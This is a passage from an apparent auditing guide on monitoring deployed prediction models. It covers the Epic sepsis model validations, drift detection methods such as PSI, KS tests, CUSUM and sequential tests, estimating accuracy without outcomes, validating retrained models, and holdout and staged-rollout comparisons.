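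Hospitals can also avoid the problem instead of correcting for it. Before switching on the alerts, a hospital can run the model in silent mode, where the software stores scores but staff do not see them. The model cannot influence outcomes during this period, but those outcomes cannot show how it performs a year after launch. Withholding the output for a few randomly chosen patients would keep providing outcomes unaffected by the model, but this is ethically difficult once staff rely on the warnings. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* instead recommends a model that estimates a patient's risk under a specified treatment. An auditor could then compare each prediction with the outcome under the treatment the patient actually received.

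A model's influence can also make it look better than it is. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2025), van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the hospital adopts a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows, and reserves radiotherapy for patients with good prospects. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital now withholds it from patients who would have benefited.

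| Invented figures | Survivors among 100 patients with slow tumours | Survivors among 100 patients with fast tumours | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gets radiotherapy | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Only patients with slow tumours get it | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

The AUC rises even though twenty more patients die. The paper also proves, for a simplified setting, that a model that is well calibrated both before and after its introduction is useless for decisions, because the outcomes haven't changed. So the auditor should also check who received treatment before and after the launch, and how patients fared overall. But Ansari and colleagues point out that a bad flu season or another new treatment can also change these figures.

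### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an electronic health records company, released a model for predicting sepsis in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, published by University of Michigan researchers in 2021, reports an AUC of 0.63 for the model, based on 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 patients at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019.

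Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the hospitalisations. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised alerts in 6,971 hospitalisations and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. Recall was therefore 33% and precision 12%. Staff would have had to assess eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

*Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a statement from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI), attributes the gap in AUC to different definitions of sepsis. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of federal health agencies and excluded scores recorded after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis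 was not wrong, but its definition was not the clinically meaningful one.

Epic disputed the findings in a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic said that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals do before launch. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would have pushed recall below 33% and left the AUC unchanged. The point about tuning is stronger, because the study does not show how well a well-tuned installation could have performed.

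Epic also said that the model's purpose was to find patients whom clinicians might miss, and that it would probably have identified 183 such patients, who had sepsis and did not get antibiotics in time. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade publication, 60% of the 1,709 patients whom the model missed got antibiotics in time, which leaves about 680 who did not. The model thus flagged a smaller share of the patients treated late (183 of roughly 870, or 21%) than of those treated promptly (39%).

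Later studies of the first version mostly agreed with the Michigan result. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with 922,754 cases and calculated an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses. In 2024, *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* tested it in two county emergency departments in Houston and, like several other evaluations, found it weak.

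Epic released a second version in 2022, with a different type of model that hospitals can tune on their own patients' data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed this version at four health systems right after its introduction, while the first version kept running in the background. The Boston study by Tuttle and colleagues tested the second version in silent mode, without local tuning.

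| Where and when | Version | Hospital visits | AUC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–2019 | First | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | First | 227,091 | 0.65–0.84 | 60% | 7–14% |
| Four health systems, 2023–2025 | Second, tuned | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Boston area, 2024 | Second, not tuned | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

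This time Epic's own figure, an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86, is consistent with the outside results. The second version beat the first at all four health systems. However, the comparison may make the second version look better than it is, because the studies count a patient as having sepsis only if a clinician ordered antibiotics and a laboratory culture. An alert from the second version could prompt those orders and so make its own prediction more likely to count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not changed since the switch. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because alerts from the first version could have inflated the earlier rates in the same way. The Boston result does not have this problem because nobody saw the scores. The definition also leaves out any patient with sepsis whom both the model and the clinicians missed.

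Differences between hospitals are still large. To reach a recall of 60%, Michigan needed an alert threshold of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta needed 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more cases than it expected. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis within the first hour, before they had a blood count, because the model gives no reliable score without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers recall there to about 42%.

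The table counts each hospital visit once. When Tuttle and colleagues instead checked each score against what happened in the next eight hours, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62 and precision fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every true one. They argue that the usual method overstates a model's performance, partly because patients without sepsis tend to go home sooner and have less time to trigger a false alarm.

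Wong and colleagues also scored individual predictions and got a much better AUC of 0.75 to 0.85 for the next 12 hours. Part of the difference may be due to local tuning, and part may be because Tuttle and colleagues compared patients at the same hour of their stay, which kept the early timing of most sepsis from raising the model's score. A hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list can reasonably rely on the figures per visit, but if a nurse has to respond to every alert, the figures per prediction are closer to what the nurse will experience.

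According to Epic, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second version as of August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first. An auditor at an organisation that still uses the first version should ask why it has not switched.

### Deployed models over several years

Most of these validations cover a few months, and many organisations do not plan longer follow-ups. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* cites a finding that only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

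The study of American veterans by Kolla and colleagues is among the largest, with 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million people. The health service flags the tenth of veterans with the highest predicted risk. Precision was stable for scores from 2016 to 2018, but by 2020 it had fallen from 18.3% to 14.3%, which meant about 18,000 more false positives. The study calls this performance drift. But recall stayed at about 48%, while the share of veterans who went to hospital or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%. Since the service always flags a tenth of veterans, precision follows from these figures:

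- 2016: 0.48 × 3.76% ÷ 10% ≈ 18%
- 2020: 0.48 × 2.97% ÷ 10% ≈ 14%

Nearly all of the decline therefore came from the lower base rate, and the model was about as good at picking out high-risk veterans as before. The decline still matters because the health service uses the flagged group to measure how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and a larger share of that group are now false positives.

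The cause of the lower base rate is less clear. The study links the drift to the pandemic, but most of the drop had already appeared in outcomes from the winter of 2019–2020, which ended just as the pandemic reached American hospitals. An auditor would want to rule out a change in how the service records admissions. The health service introduced this version of the model only in January 2019, and the researchers recalculated the scores for every year, so the stable early results show how the model would have performed rather than how it performed in use.

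*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models at a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. It tracked the AUC and the calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are spread as widely as they should be. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

| What the model predicts | AUC before launch | AUC in first six months | AUC later | Slope before launch | Slope in first six months | Slope later |
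|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move to intensive care | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatients | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adverse outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

The first two models' calibration was clearly worse within six months, although their AUC had barely changed. By contrast, the scan model's AUC fell more and its calibration worsened less. The study does not name the models. It excluded any that the organisation had retrained or given a new threshold, so it shows what can happen to a model that nobody adjusts. Models with regular maintenance may do better.

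Some models' performance stays stable in use. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* describes a hospital warning system whose most urgent alerts had a precision of 60%, compared with 16% for the standard score, though the standard score caught more of the deteriorating patients. The planned evaluation ended in January 2025, and an informal follow-up by the model's own developers found that performance was still stable that September. Such a follow-up is modest evidence, but it is useful to consider alongside the widely quoted figure that 91% of models degrade. *High Time for Pathology AI* explains that this figure comes from 128 combinations of models and datasets in several fields, and does not estimate how many deployed medical tools will get worse.

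Banks seldom publish results for their live models, so researchers test models on old loan records. In *PDx* (2025), every model that was not updated got worse over time on all three loan datasets. *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026) found no loss of AUC on later loans, but the Brier score, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0), worsened by almost 0.05. A lender that only ranks applicants might not notice such a change, but one that sets interest rates from the predicted probability of default could charge too little on thousands of loans while its AUC stayed the same.

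## Signals available before outcomes are known

While a bank waits to learn which borrowers default, it can monitor signals that don't depend on outcomes, such as the mix of applicants and the scores they receive. These signals are available within hours, but they show only that something has changed, not whether the model has got worse.

### What an organisation can watch

| Signal | Example at the invented tax office | What it can miss |
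|---|---|---|
| Inputs | More claims come from people with several small incomes | A change in what makes a claim faulty |
| Scores | The share of claims in the high band rises from 8% to 12% | A change in what makes a claim faulty |
| Missing or impossible values | The income field arrives blank | Wrong values that look plausible |
| Overrides by staff | Inspectors dismiss 20% of flags, up from 10% | Errors that inspectors also make |
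| Disagreement between models | A second model rates the same claims differently | Errors that both models make |

In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) compares signals like these and argues that an organisation needs several because each has blind spots. Overrides, for example, rise only days or weeks after a model gets worse, and they also rise when an office changes its policy or staffing.

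A change in a model's inputs can come from a real change in the world or from a broken data feed. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, give the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. If the software fails to match users with their listening records, it may fill in zeros, making it look as if those users had stopped listening. The service then needs to repair the feed. If the users really have stopped listening, more of them will leave, and the model may need an update.

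Simple rules can catch errors that statistics miss. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) used rules such as one that triggers when the predicted type of an object in a video changes rapidly. The rules found errors the models had made with high confidence, which monitoring for low confidence would have missed. A tax office could write a similar rule to flag deductions larger than the claimant's income.

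Organisations mostly monitor what is easy to measure. Input drift is among the most commonly monitored properties in the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, but only two of those sources cover concept drift.

### Measuring how far a distribution has moved

The *population stability index* (PSI) divides an input or a score into bins and compares each bin's share of cases with its share in a reference period:

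PSI = sum over all bins of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

| Bin | Old share | New share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) ≈ 0.022 |
| Medium | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) ≈ 0.041 |
| Total | | | about 0.06 |

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.2 counts as a significant shift. This example would not be flagged, even though the high bin has grown by half. Solozobov points out that these thresholds have no theoretical basis and no known error rate.

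These signals can fail badly, as the tax office's case shows. After the office put the warning on its form, precision fell from 47% to 14%. If recall and specificity stayed the same in every band, the high band shrank from 8.0% to 3.4% of claims, the medium band shrank from 9.0% to 8.0%, and the low band grew from 83.0% to 88.6%, which gives a population stability index (PSI) of only about 0.04 for the scores.

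With few cases, PSI has the opposite problem. With ten bins and a large reference sample, chance alone gives an average PSI of about 9 ÷ n, where n is the number of new cases. For 50 cases that is 0.18, so an office that watches several inputs will often see at least one above 0.2. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data without any drift, with an alarm level of 0.2:

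| Cases per day | Days with a false PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30 |
| 100 | 29 |
| 150 | 12 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 300 | 0 |

A *two-sample test* instead checks whether chance could explain the difference between old and new cases. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares the share of old and new cases at or below each possible value and finds the largest gap. In the PSI example, 50% of old cases and 40% of new ones are in the low bin, a gap of 10 percentage points. For a continuous score and a large reference sample, a gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds about 1.36 ÷ √n, where n is the number of new cases. With 100 new cases the threshold is 13.6 points, so a gap of 10 is not significant. With 100,000 it is 0.4 points, so even shifts too small to matter can be significant.

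In Singh's simulation, the KS test gave a false alarm on fewer than one day in 30 and detected up to 90% of the days with an inserted shift. The MMD test also gave very few false alarms but missed nearly every shift. An auditor who compared only false-alarm rates would have rated the two tests about equally.

### Looking many times

An organisation that runs 50 independent tests a week at the 5% level will have at least one false alarm in

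1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% of weeks

and about 130 false alarms a year. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the level by the number of tests. At 0.1% per test, only about 5% of weeks have a false alarm, but each test now needs stronger evidence and will miss more small shifts. Singh reports this trade-off too, although the detailed counts of false alarms are the same with and without the correction, so the experiment adds little support.

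Testing each week separately also wastes information, because a small shift that lasts for months may never be significant in any one week. A *cumulative-sum chart* (CUSUM) adds up the small deviations:

new total = the larger of 0 and (old total + this week's value − normal value − allowance)

The allowance stops ordinary variation from building up. Suppose the tax office handles 1,000 claims a week, normally flags 17% of them, and sets an allowance of 1 point and an alarm at 5.

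| Week | Share flagged | Change to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 20% | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 19% | +1 | 4 |
| 5 | 20% | +2 | 6 (alarm) |

A rule that tested each week separately, with a limit of three standard errors, would have raised an alarm only if the share exceeded 20.6%, which did not happen in any week.

Once outcomes arrive, the same chart can track the model's errors. Errors may rise only after the inputs have changed, so these alarms can come late (*Integrating Machine Learning and Uncertainty Quantification for Real-Time Decision-Making in Digital Twins*, 2026). In the supply-chain forecasts of *DriftGuard* (2026), an error-based detector caught 92% of drifts but took 12 days, while statistical tests took six days but gave more false alarms.

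An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if somebody looks at the results once. If somebody looks every day and acts on the first significant result, the chance grows with every look. A *sequential test* keeps the chance within 5% however often people look.

One such test works like a bet. Suppose that inspectors normally override 10% of the model's flags, and the office wants to know if the rate has risen to 20%. It starts a tally at 1. Each override multiplies the tally by 2 (20% ÷ 10%), and each accepted flag multiplies it by 0.89 (80% ÷ 90%). If the true rate is still 10%, the average multiplier is

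0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.89 ≈ 1

so the tally has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that it *ever* reaches 20 to one in 20, or 5%. If the rate is 20% from the start, the tally reaches 20 after roughly 75 decisions.

The method is slow to detect a change that comes late. During 1,000 normal decisions the tally typically shrinks to almost nothing, and after a rise to 20% it would take around 900 more decisions to reach the alarm level. The office can restart the tally every month, but each restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. Solozobov recommends sequential tests for monitoring but used fixed thresholds in the experiments, because combining many signals in one sequential test is still an open problem.

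### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

If a model is well calibrated, its own probabilities predict how often it will be right. The tax office's 170 flagged claims consist of 80 scored at 75% and 90 scored at 22%, so the expected precision is

(80 × 75% + 90 × 22%) ÷ 170 ≈ 47%

which matches what the inspectors found. After the warning, the office flags about 34 high and 80 medium claims in every thousand, and the same calculation gives 38%. The true figure is 14%. The estimate moved in the right direction but missed most of the decline, because the warning had also made the probabilities wrong.

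In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) estimate a model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence, without needing calibrated probabilities. Using old cases with known outcomes, they set a confidence threshold so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy. If the model is right in 89% of old cases, 89% of them exceed the threshold. If only 80% of new cases exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 80%. In tests on image and text data, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the link between confidence and correctness is the same in new cases as in old ones.

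*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) describes MOVAL, a tool that corrects a model's overconfidence separately for each class. This matters when one class is rare, because a single correction would mostly reflect the common class.

Another approach, *importance weighting*, reuses old outcomes. If delivery riders used to make 10% of claims and now make 30%, each old claim from a rider counts three times as much in the new estimate. The method assumes that riders' claims with the same inputs are as likely to be faulty as before. *Optimal transport* instead assumes that the recorded inputs have changed but the outcomes have not, as when a data feed breaks. Leest and colleagues tried both methods on the streaming data, for which they knew the true F1 score (a combination of precision and recall, from 0 to 1).

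| What changed | Error if one assumes no change | Error of importance weighting | Error of optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Half the activity records turned to zero | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption held, but did worse than repeating the old score when the assumption failed. An auditor who sees an accuracy estimate on a dashboard should therefore ask what assumption the estimate depends on and whether anybody has ruled out a broken data feed.

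Disagreement between models can serve as an alarm even if it doesn't measure accuracy. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, generate many slight variants of a model and record how much the most deviant variant disagrees with it on familiar cases. If the disagreement on new cases is unusually high by comparison, the method raises an alarm. With 10 new cases, it detected 89% of harmful shifts in tissue images from different hospitals, but 38% in heart-disease records. With 50 cases, it detected 99% and 69%, although the heart-disease results varied widely between runs.

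### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose the tax office receives exactly the same claims in two scenarios. In the first, the model classifies 89% of them correctly. In the second, the status of every claim is reversed between sound and faulty, so the model classifies only 11% correctly. A method that uses only the claims, the model's scores and old outcomes has the same information in both scenarios, so it must give the same estimate of accuracy. An estimate of 89% would be wrong by 78 points in the second scenario, and an estimate of 50% would be wrong by 39 points in both.

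The reversal is extreme, but the argument also applies to small changes, such as a higher limit on home-office deductions. Garg and colleagues prove that a method that must work for any model can determine accuracy only if its assumptions fix how likely each outcome is for each input. This is because if a method could determine the accuracy of two models that differ only on delivery riders' claims, the difference would show whether most of those claims are faulty, which nobody can learn from the claims alone. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves a similar limit for models that output a set of possible answers.

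Experiments agree with the theory. Solozobov altered a set of 590,540 online transactions, some of them fraudulent, and monitored a model's inputs, scores and uncertainty. The monitoring detected changes in the inputs in every period, but detected nothing when only the relation between inputs and fraud changed. Such a change is a realistic danger in fraud detection because criminals try to make their transactions look normal.

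The proof does not show that such changes are common. It is reasonable to assume that the signs of disease in a retinal photograph will still indicate disease next year, but much less so that fraudsters will keep their methods. Knowing a few outcomes also helps a great deal. Ten randomly chosen inspections would almost certainly distinguish an accuracy of 89% from one of 11%, though detecting a fall from 89% to 84% would take hundreds.

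### How often models degrade, and whether alarms notice

Recent studies disagree about how quickly models get worse with age. In *Drift Happens* (2026), image models lost about 7 to 9 points of accuracy on yearbook photographs taken later than those in their training data. *Temporal Generalization* (2025) shows a widening gap between a model trained once, in January 2012, and one updated every month. Researchers choose such datasets because the data changes over time, so these results probably overstate the problem for a typical model.

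Results from hospitals are more mixed. Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on records from before 2018 to predict death within 14 days, and found little or no loss of performance in the six-month periods that followed. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) summarises two older studies. In Maryland, models predicting deaths in hospital stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined, whereas models of risk in British heart surgery clearly degraded between 2012 and 2019.

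Stability can also be a poor sign of quality. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) compared methods for building clinical models that hold up over time. One method lost the least performance over eight years (1.8%), so an auditor who checked only for decline would have preferred it. But it also had the lowest worst-case performance when new, because it gave little weight to any single predictor.

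Drift alarms are a poor guide to losses in performance. Engineers use them instead of measuring performance, but Leest and colleagues note that the alarms correlate only weakly with it. In the fraud data from *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), at least one input had clearly shifted in every period, with KS gaps of 16 to 23 points, yet performance did not fall significantly. In the hospital study, other detectors raised more alarms than Nguyen's method, even though the model was working about as well as before.

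A drift alarm is therefore a good reason to collect outcomes early, for example by inspecting a random sample of this week's claims. Auditors cannot conclude from an alarm alone that the model has failed, or from a year without alarms that it works.

### Testing the monitoring itself

An auditor can test an alarm with a *replay* of a past failure, feeding the data from that period to the monitoring software day by day, with only the information available at the time. If the precision of the tax office's model fell sharply in March, the auditor starts the replay in January and notes when the alarm goes off. The alarm's thresholds must date from before the failure, because the office may have adjusted any later ones to catch this particular case.

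Most organisations have few documented failures, so the auditor also inserts faults into a copy of the system, where they cannot affect real decisions.

| Inserted fault | Signal that should react |
|---|---|
| The income field is blank in 30% of claims | Missing values |
| Monthly income replaces annual income | Distribution of the income field |
| The software swaps the formulas for two groups | Distribution of scores within each group |
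| Some valid claims become faulty, with the same inputs | None, until inspectors' results arrive |

The organisation can learn from the last fault what its early signals cannot detect. Those signals can also miss errors that existed from the start. Two formulas in the Dutch probation software had been swapped since 2018, so a monitor that used the first months of live scores as its reference would have detected no change. The reference should therefore include scores the tested model produced before launch.

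Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, tested 14 detectors on seven real datasets in this way. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, inserted one drift at a random point, and repeated this 50 times for each type of drift. A detection counted only if it came within a fixed period after the drift. They then measured three things:

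- **Recall**, the share of inserted drifts that the detector caught in time.
- **Detection delay**, the time from the start of the drift to the alarm.
- **False-alarm rate**, the number of alarms outside that period, per unit of time.

Detection delay covers only the drifts the detector caught, so a detector that catches only the easiest ones can look fast. An auditor should always report the delay together with recall.

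No detector was best for every type of drift. One that monitored only the inputs had the best average rank, 1.0, when the researchers suddenly scrambled the order of the inputs, but ranked about 13th of 14 when they changed the outcomes instead. CUSUM ranked in the middle or lower half for most types of drift. Nearly all detectors did worse when the drift was gradual, so a test with only sudden drift will overstate how well a monitor performs.

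Shuffling also removes seasonal and holiday patterns, which cause many false alarms in practice. The auditor should therefore measure false alarms on a real, unshuffled year in which the model is known to have worked well. The benchmark gave error-based detectors each outcome immediately, so a tax office whose inspections take six weeks has to add six weeks to the detection delay.

If the auditor inserts 40 faults and the monitor catches 34 in time, its recall is 85%, though the true value could be between about 70% and 94%. Whether a delay in the alarm is acceptable depends on its cost. After the warning, the tax office loses $1,800 on inspections for every thousand claims. At 100,000 claims a year, a 12-week delay would cost about $42,000.

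Leest and colleagues note that a failure that empties a whole group of columns may barely affect a model, while slightly outdated values in another column may badly degrade its predictions. The auditor can insert each fault into old cases with known outcomes to measure how much it reduces accuracy, and then check that the monitor detects the harmful ones.

### When retraining helps and when it does harm

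The right repair depends on the cause. If a data feed is broken, retraining fits the model to broken data, and its predictions will be wrong again once somebody fixes the feed. If only the base rate has changed, as at the tax office, a new threshold or recalibrated scores may be enough. Retraining is most useful when the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed and the organisation has enough new outcomes to train on.

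Old data can still be valuable after drift. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (2022) found that mixing data from before and after a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes made models worse, but that mixing mostly made no clear difference when only the inputs had changed. An organisation that discards its old data at every drift alarm may therefore be losing useful cases unnecessarily.

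In *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, Vaquet and Hinder (2026) tested what happens when alarms trigger updates automatically. They generated 500 artificial data streams of each of four types, each with one sudden change in the middle. All the models kept learning from new cases, and some also restarted from scratch whenever a detector raised an alarm. Restarting clearly helped when the change was severe, such as a reversal of the outcomes. When the change was mild, models that restarted after a correct alarm did worse than those that kept learning without restarting.

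False alarms did more consistent damage. More false alarms were associated with more errors in 26 of 36 combinations of data, model and detector, and with fewer errors in only two. The study used artificial data and a drastic form of update, so a bank that retrains on five years of loans would probably be harmed less by a false alarm. But a bank that ran 50 tests a week at the 5% level and retrained at every alarm would retrain almost every week even if nothing had changed.

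Retraining may also restore only part of a model's lost accuracy. In the *DriftGuard* experiments, mild drift raised the forecasting error from 4.8% to 12.6%, and the automatic repair lowered it to 6.9%. Severe drift raised it to 21.7%, and the repair lowered it to 9.8%, about twice the original level.

The new data can also be flawed. If the tax office retrains only on claims that its inspectors opened, the model learns little about the faults it used to miss. If the model's predictions have changed the outcomes, it may learn from the effects of its own predictions. Solozobov adds that when outcomes arrive late, fraudsters can add misleading cases to the training data before anyone notices.

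### Checking that someone validated an update

For each update in the change log, the auditor checks whether the old and new versions were compared on the same recent cases, none of them used to train either version. The cases should be later than the training data, because a random split of old data shows only how well the new version would have handled the past. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026) tests how quickly new outcomes can replace outdated evidence in choosing between versions.

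The auditor can often repeat the comparison. Suppose that on 1,000 recent claims with known outcomes, only the new version is right about 40 and only the old version is right about 25. The two agree on the rest, which therefore say nothing about which is better. The new version is ahead by 15 claims, or 1.5 points of accuracy. If the versions were equally good, the standard error of that lead would be

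√(40 + 25) ≈ 8.1 claims

so the lead is about 1.9 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap at least this large in either direction about one time in sixteen. If the office's policy requires significance at the 5% level, this update should not have gone live on that evidence.

The auditor repeats the check for each important group, since better results for salaried employees can hide worse results for delivery riders. The auditor also checks performance at the threshold in use, as well as the AUC. If the approval is dated after the update went live, the validation did not control whether the update was released. The file fingerprint should show that the version on the server is the one that passed validation.

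The review of digital twins describes one safe arrangement, in which the updated model runs in parallel with the live one and affects decisions only after validation. If the organisation has done this, the auditor should find a period in the logs with two scores for every case. The organisation should also keep the old version ready to restore, and the auditor can check this by asking staff to restore it on a test server and timing how long it takes.

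## Controlled comparisons in live use

A sepsis model can rank patients well, stay stable for years and pass every check on its updates, yet help very few of them. Suppose it correctly flags 100 patients who are about to deteriorate. Nurses are already treating 70 of them, dismiss the alerts for 10, and get the alerts for another 10 too late. Only the remaining 10 receive treatment because of the model, and it may not work for all of them. Precision measures only whether the alerts were correct, so it would be the same if the model had led to treatment for 90 patients.

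Measuring how much a model helps requires comparing patients' outcomes with and without it. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same patient, so the comparison needs a second group of patients. The designs below differ mainly in how similar the two groups are.

### How well people decide with a model's help

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by about half a standard deviation. In the 171 results where researchers had also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by about a third of a standard deviation. Results varied widely between experiments, so these averages are a poor forecast for any one workplace.

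An earlier analysis by the same three researchers mostly covered older kinds of AI, which are closer to the scoring models that auditors usually see. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises its findings: people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but much worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In another experiment, radiologists did not improve on average when they saw AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight. In *RareLens* (2026), doctors working on rare diseases improved a lot with a model's help but still did worse than the model alone.

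An auditor can't infer the quality of decisions made with a model from the model's accuracy. The right comparison also depends on how the organisation will use the model. A hospital that will always have doctors involved should compare doctors who use the model with doctors who don't, even if the model alone would outperform both.

### Silent running beside the existing process

Silent running, with the scores hidden from staff, shows how accurate the model is on current data and whether it would pick different people.

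*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes such a test of a model that predicts homelessness. In September 2022 the model listed 100 people as at risk, and 22 of them used homelessness services over the next year. Only 12 of the 100 received rental assistance under the existing process, and the model would have directed help to 17 people whom that process missed.

The test can't show whether rental assistance would have kept those 17 people housed, or whether staff would have followed the list. The 22% may also be too low, since the assistance that 12 people received may have kept some of them from becoming homeless. The researchers planned to run a randomised trial next.

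### Before-and-after comparison

The organisation can also compare outcomes before and after it switches the model on. This measures the combined effect of the model and the staff who work with it, but can't separate that effect from those of other changes over the same period.

*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* lists a fall of 1.9 percentage points in in-hospital deaths from sepsis after the University of California San Diego launched a sepsis model, based on 705 days before the launch and 145 days after it. The first period includes every season and the second covers less than five months, so seasonal differences alone could explain some of the fall. Organisations also tend to buy a model after a bad year, and the next year is often better with or without the model.

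Most field evidence on risk scores in courts is of this kind. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cites an analysis of 22 observational studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

### Staged introduction across sites

An organisation with several sites can introduce the model at one site after another and use the sites still waiting as a comparison. For example, if only hospital A has switched on the model's alerts, the organisation can compare it with its other hospitals.

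| | Deaths before | Deaths after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, alerts on | 10% | 8% | −2 points |
| Hospital B, still waiting | 10% | 9% | −1 point |

A before-and-after comparison would credit the alerts with 2 points. Hospital B improved by 1 point without them, so the better estimate is

−2 − (−1) = −1 point

This assumes that hospital A would also have improved by 1 point without the alerts. That is doubtful if hospital A volunteered to go first, because it may have more motivated staff or other improvements under way. Choosing the order of the sites at random removes this bias, but with only a few sites, a change at one of them, such as a new head nurse, can still distort the result. An auditor should ask who chose the order and whether the later sites received the same version of the model.

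### A random group handled without the model

The organisation can instead maintain a *holdout group* for as long as the model is in use. This is a small random share of cases that the software scores without showing staff the results.

Such a group reveals the precision that successful treatment hides. The model discussed earlier has a precision of 80%, but it appears to be 40% because treatment saves half the patients who would have deteriorated. Over a year, the model flags 1,000 patients, and the software hides the alerts for a random tenth of them.

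| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients | 900 | 100 |
| Patients who deteriorated | 360 | 80 |
| Share who deteriorated | 40% | 80% |

The right column gives the true precision, with a margin of about 8 points either way because the group is small. The 40-point gap between the columns is the benefit of the alerts, which prevented about 360 cases of deterioration among the 900 patients. Hiding alerts harmed about 40 patients in the hidden group, who deteriorated when an alert would have prevented it.

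The example assumes that nobody in the hidden group gets the extra treatment. In practice, nurses will notice and treat some of these patients without an alert, so the group shows how well the model predicts under ordinary care and what the alerts add to it. The results will be misleading if the alerts staff see for other patients change how they treat the hidden group, for example if they assume that a patient without an alert is safe.

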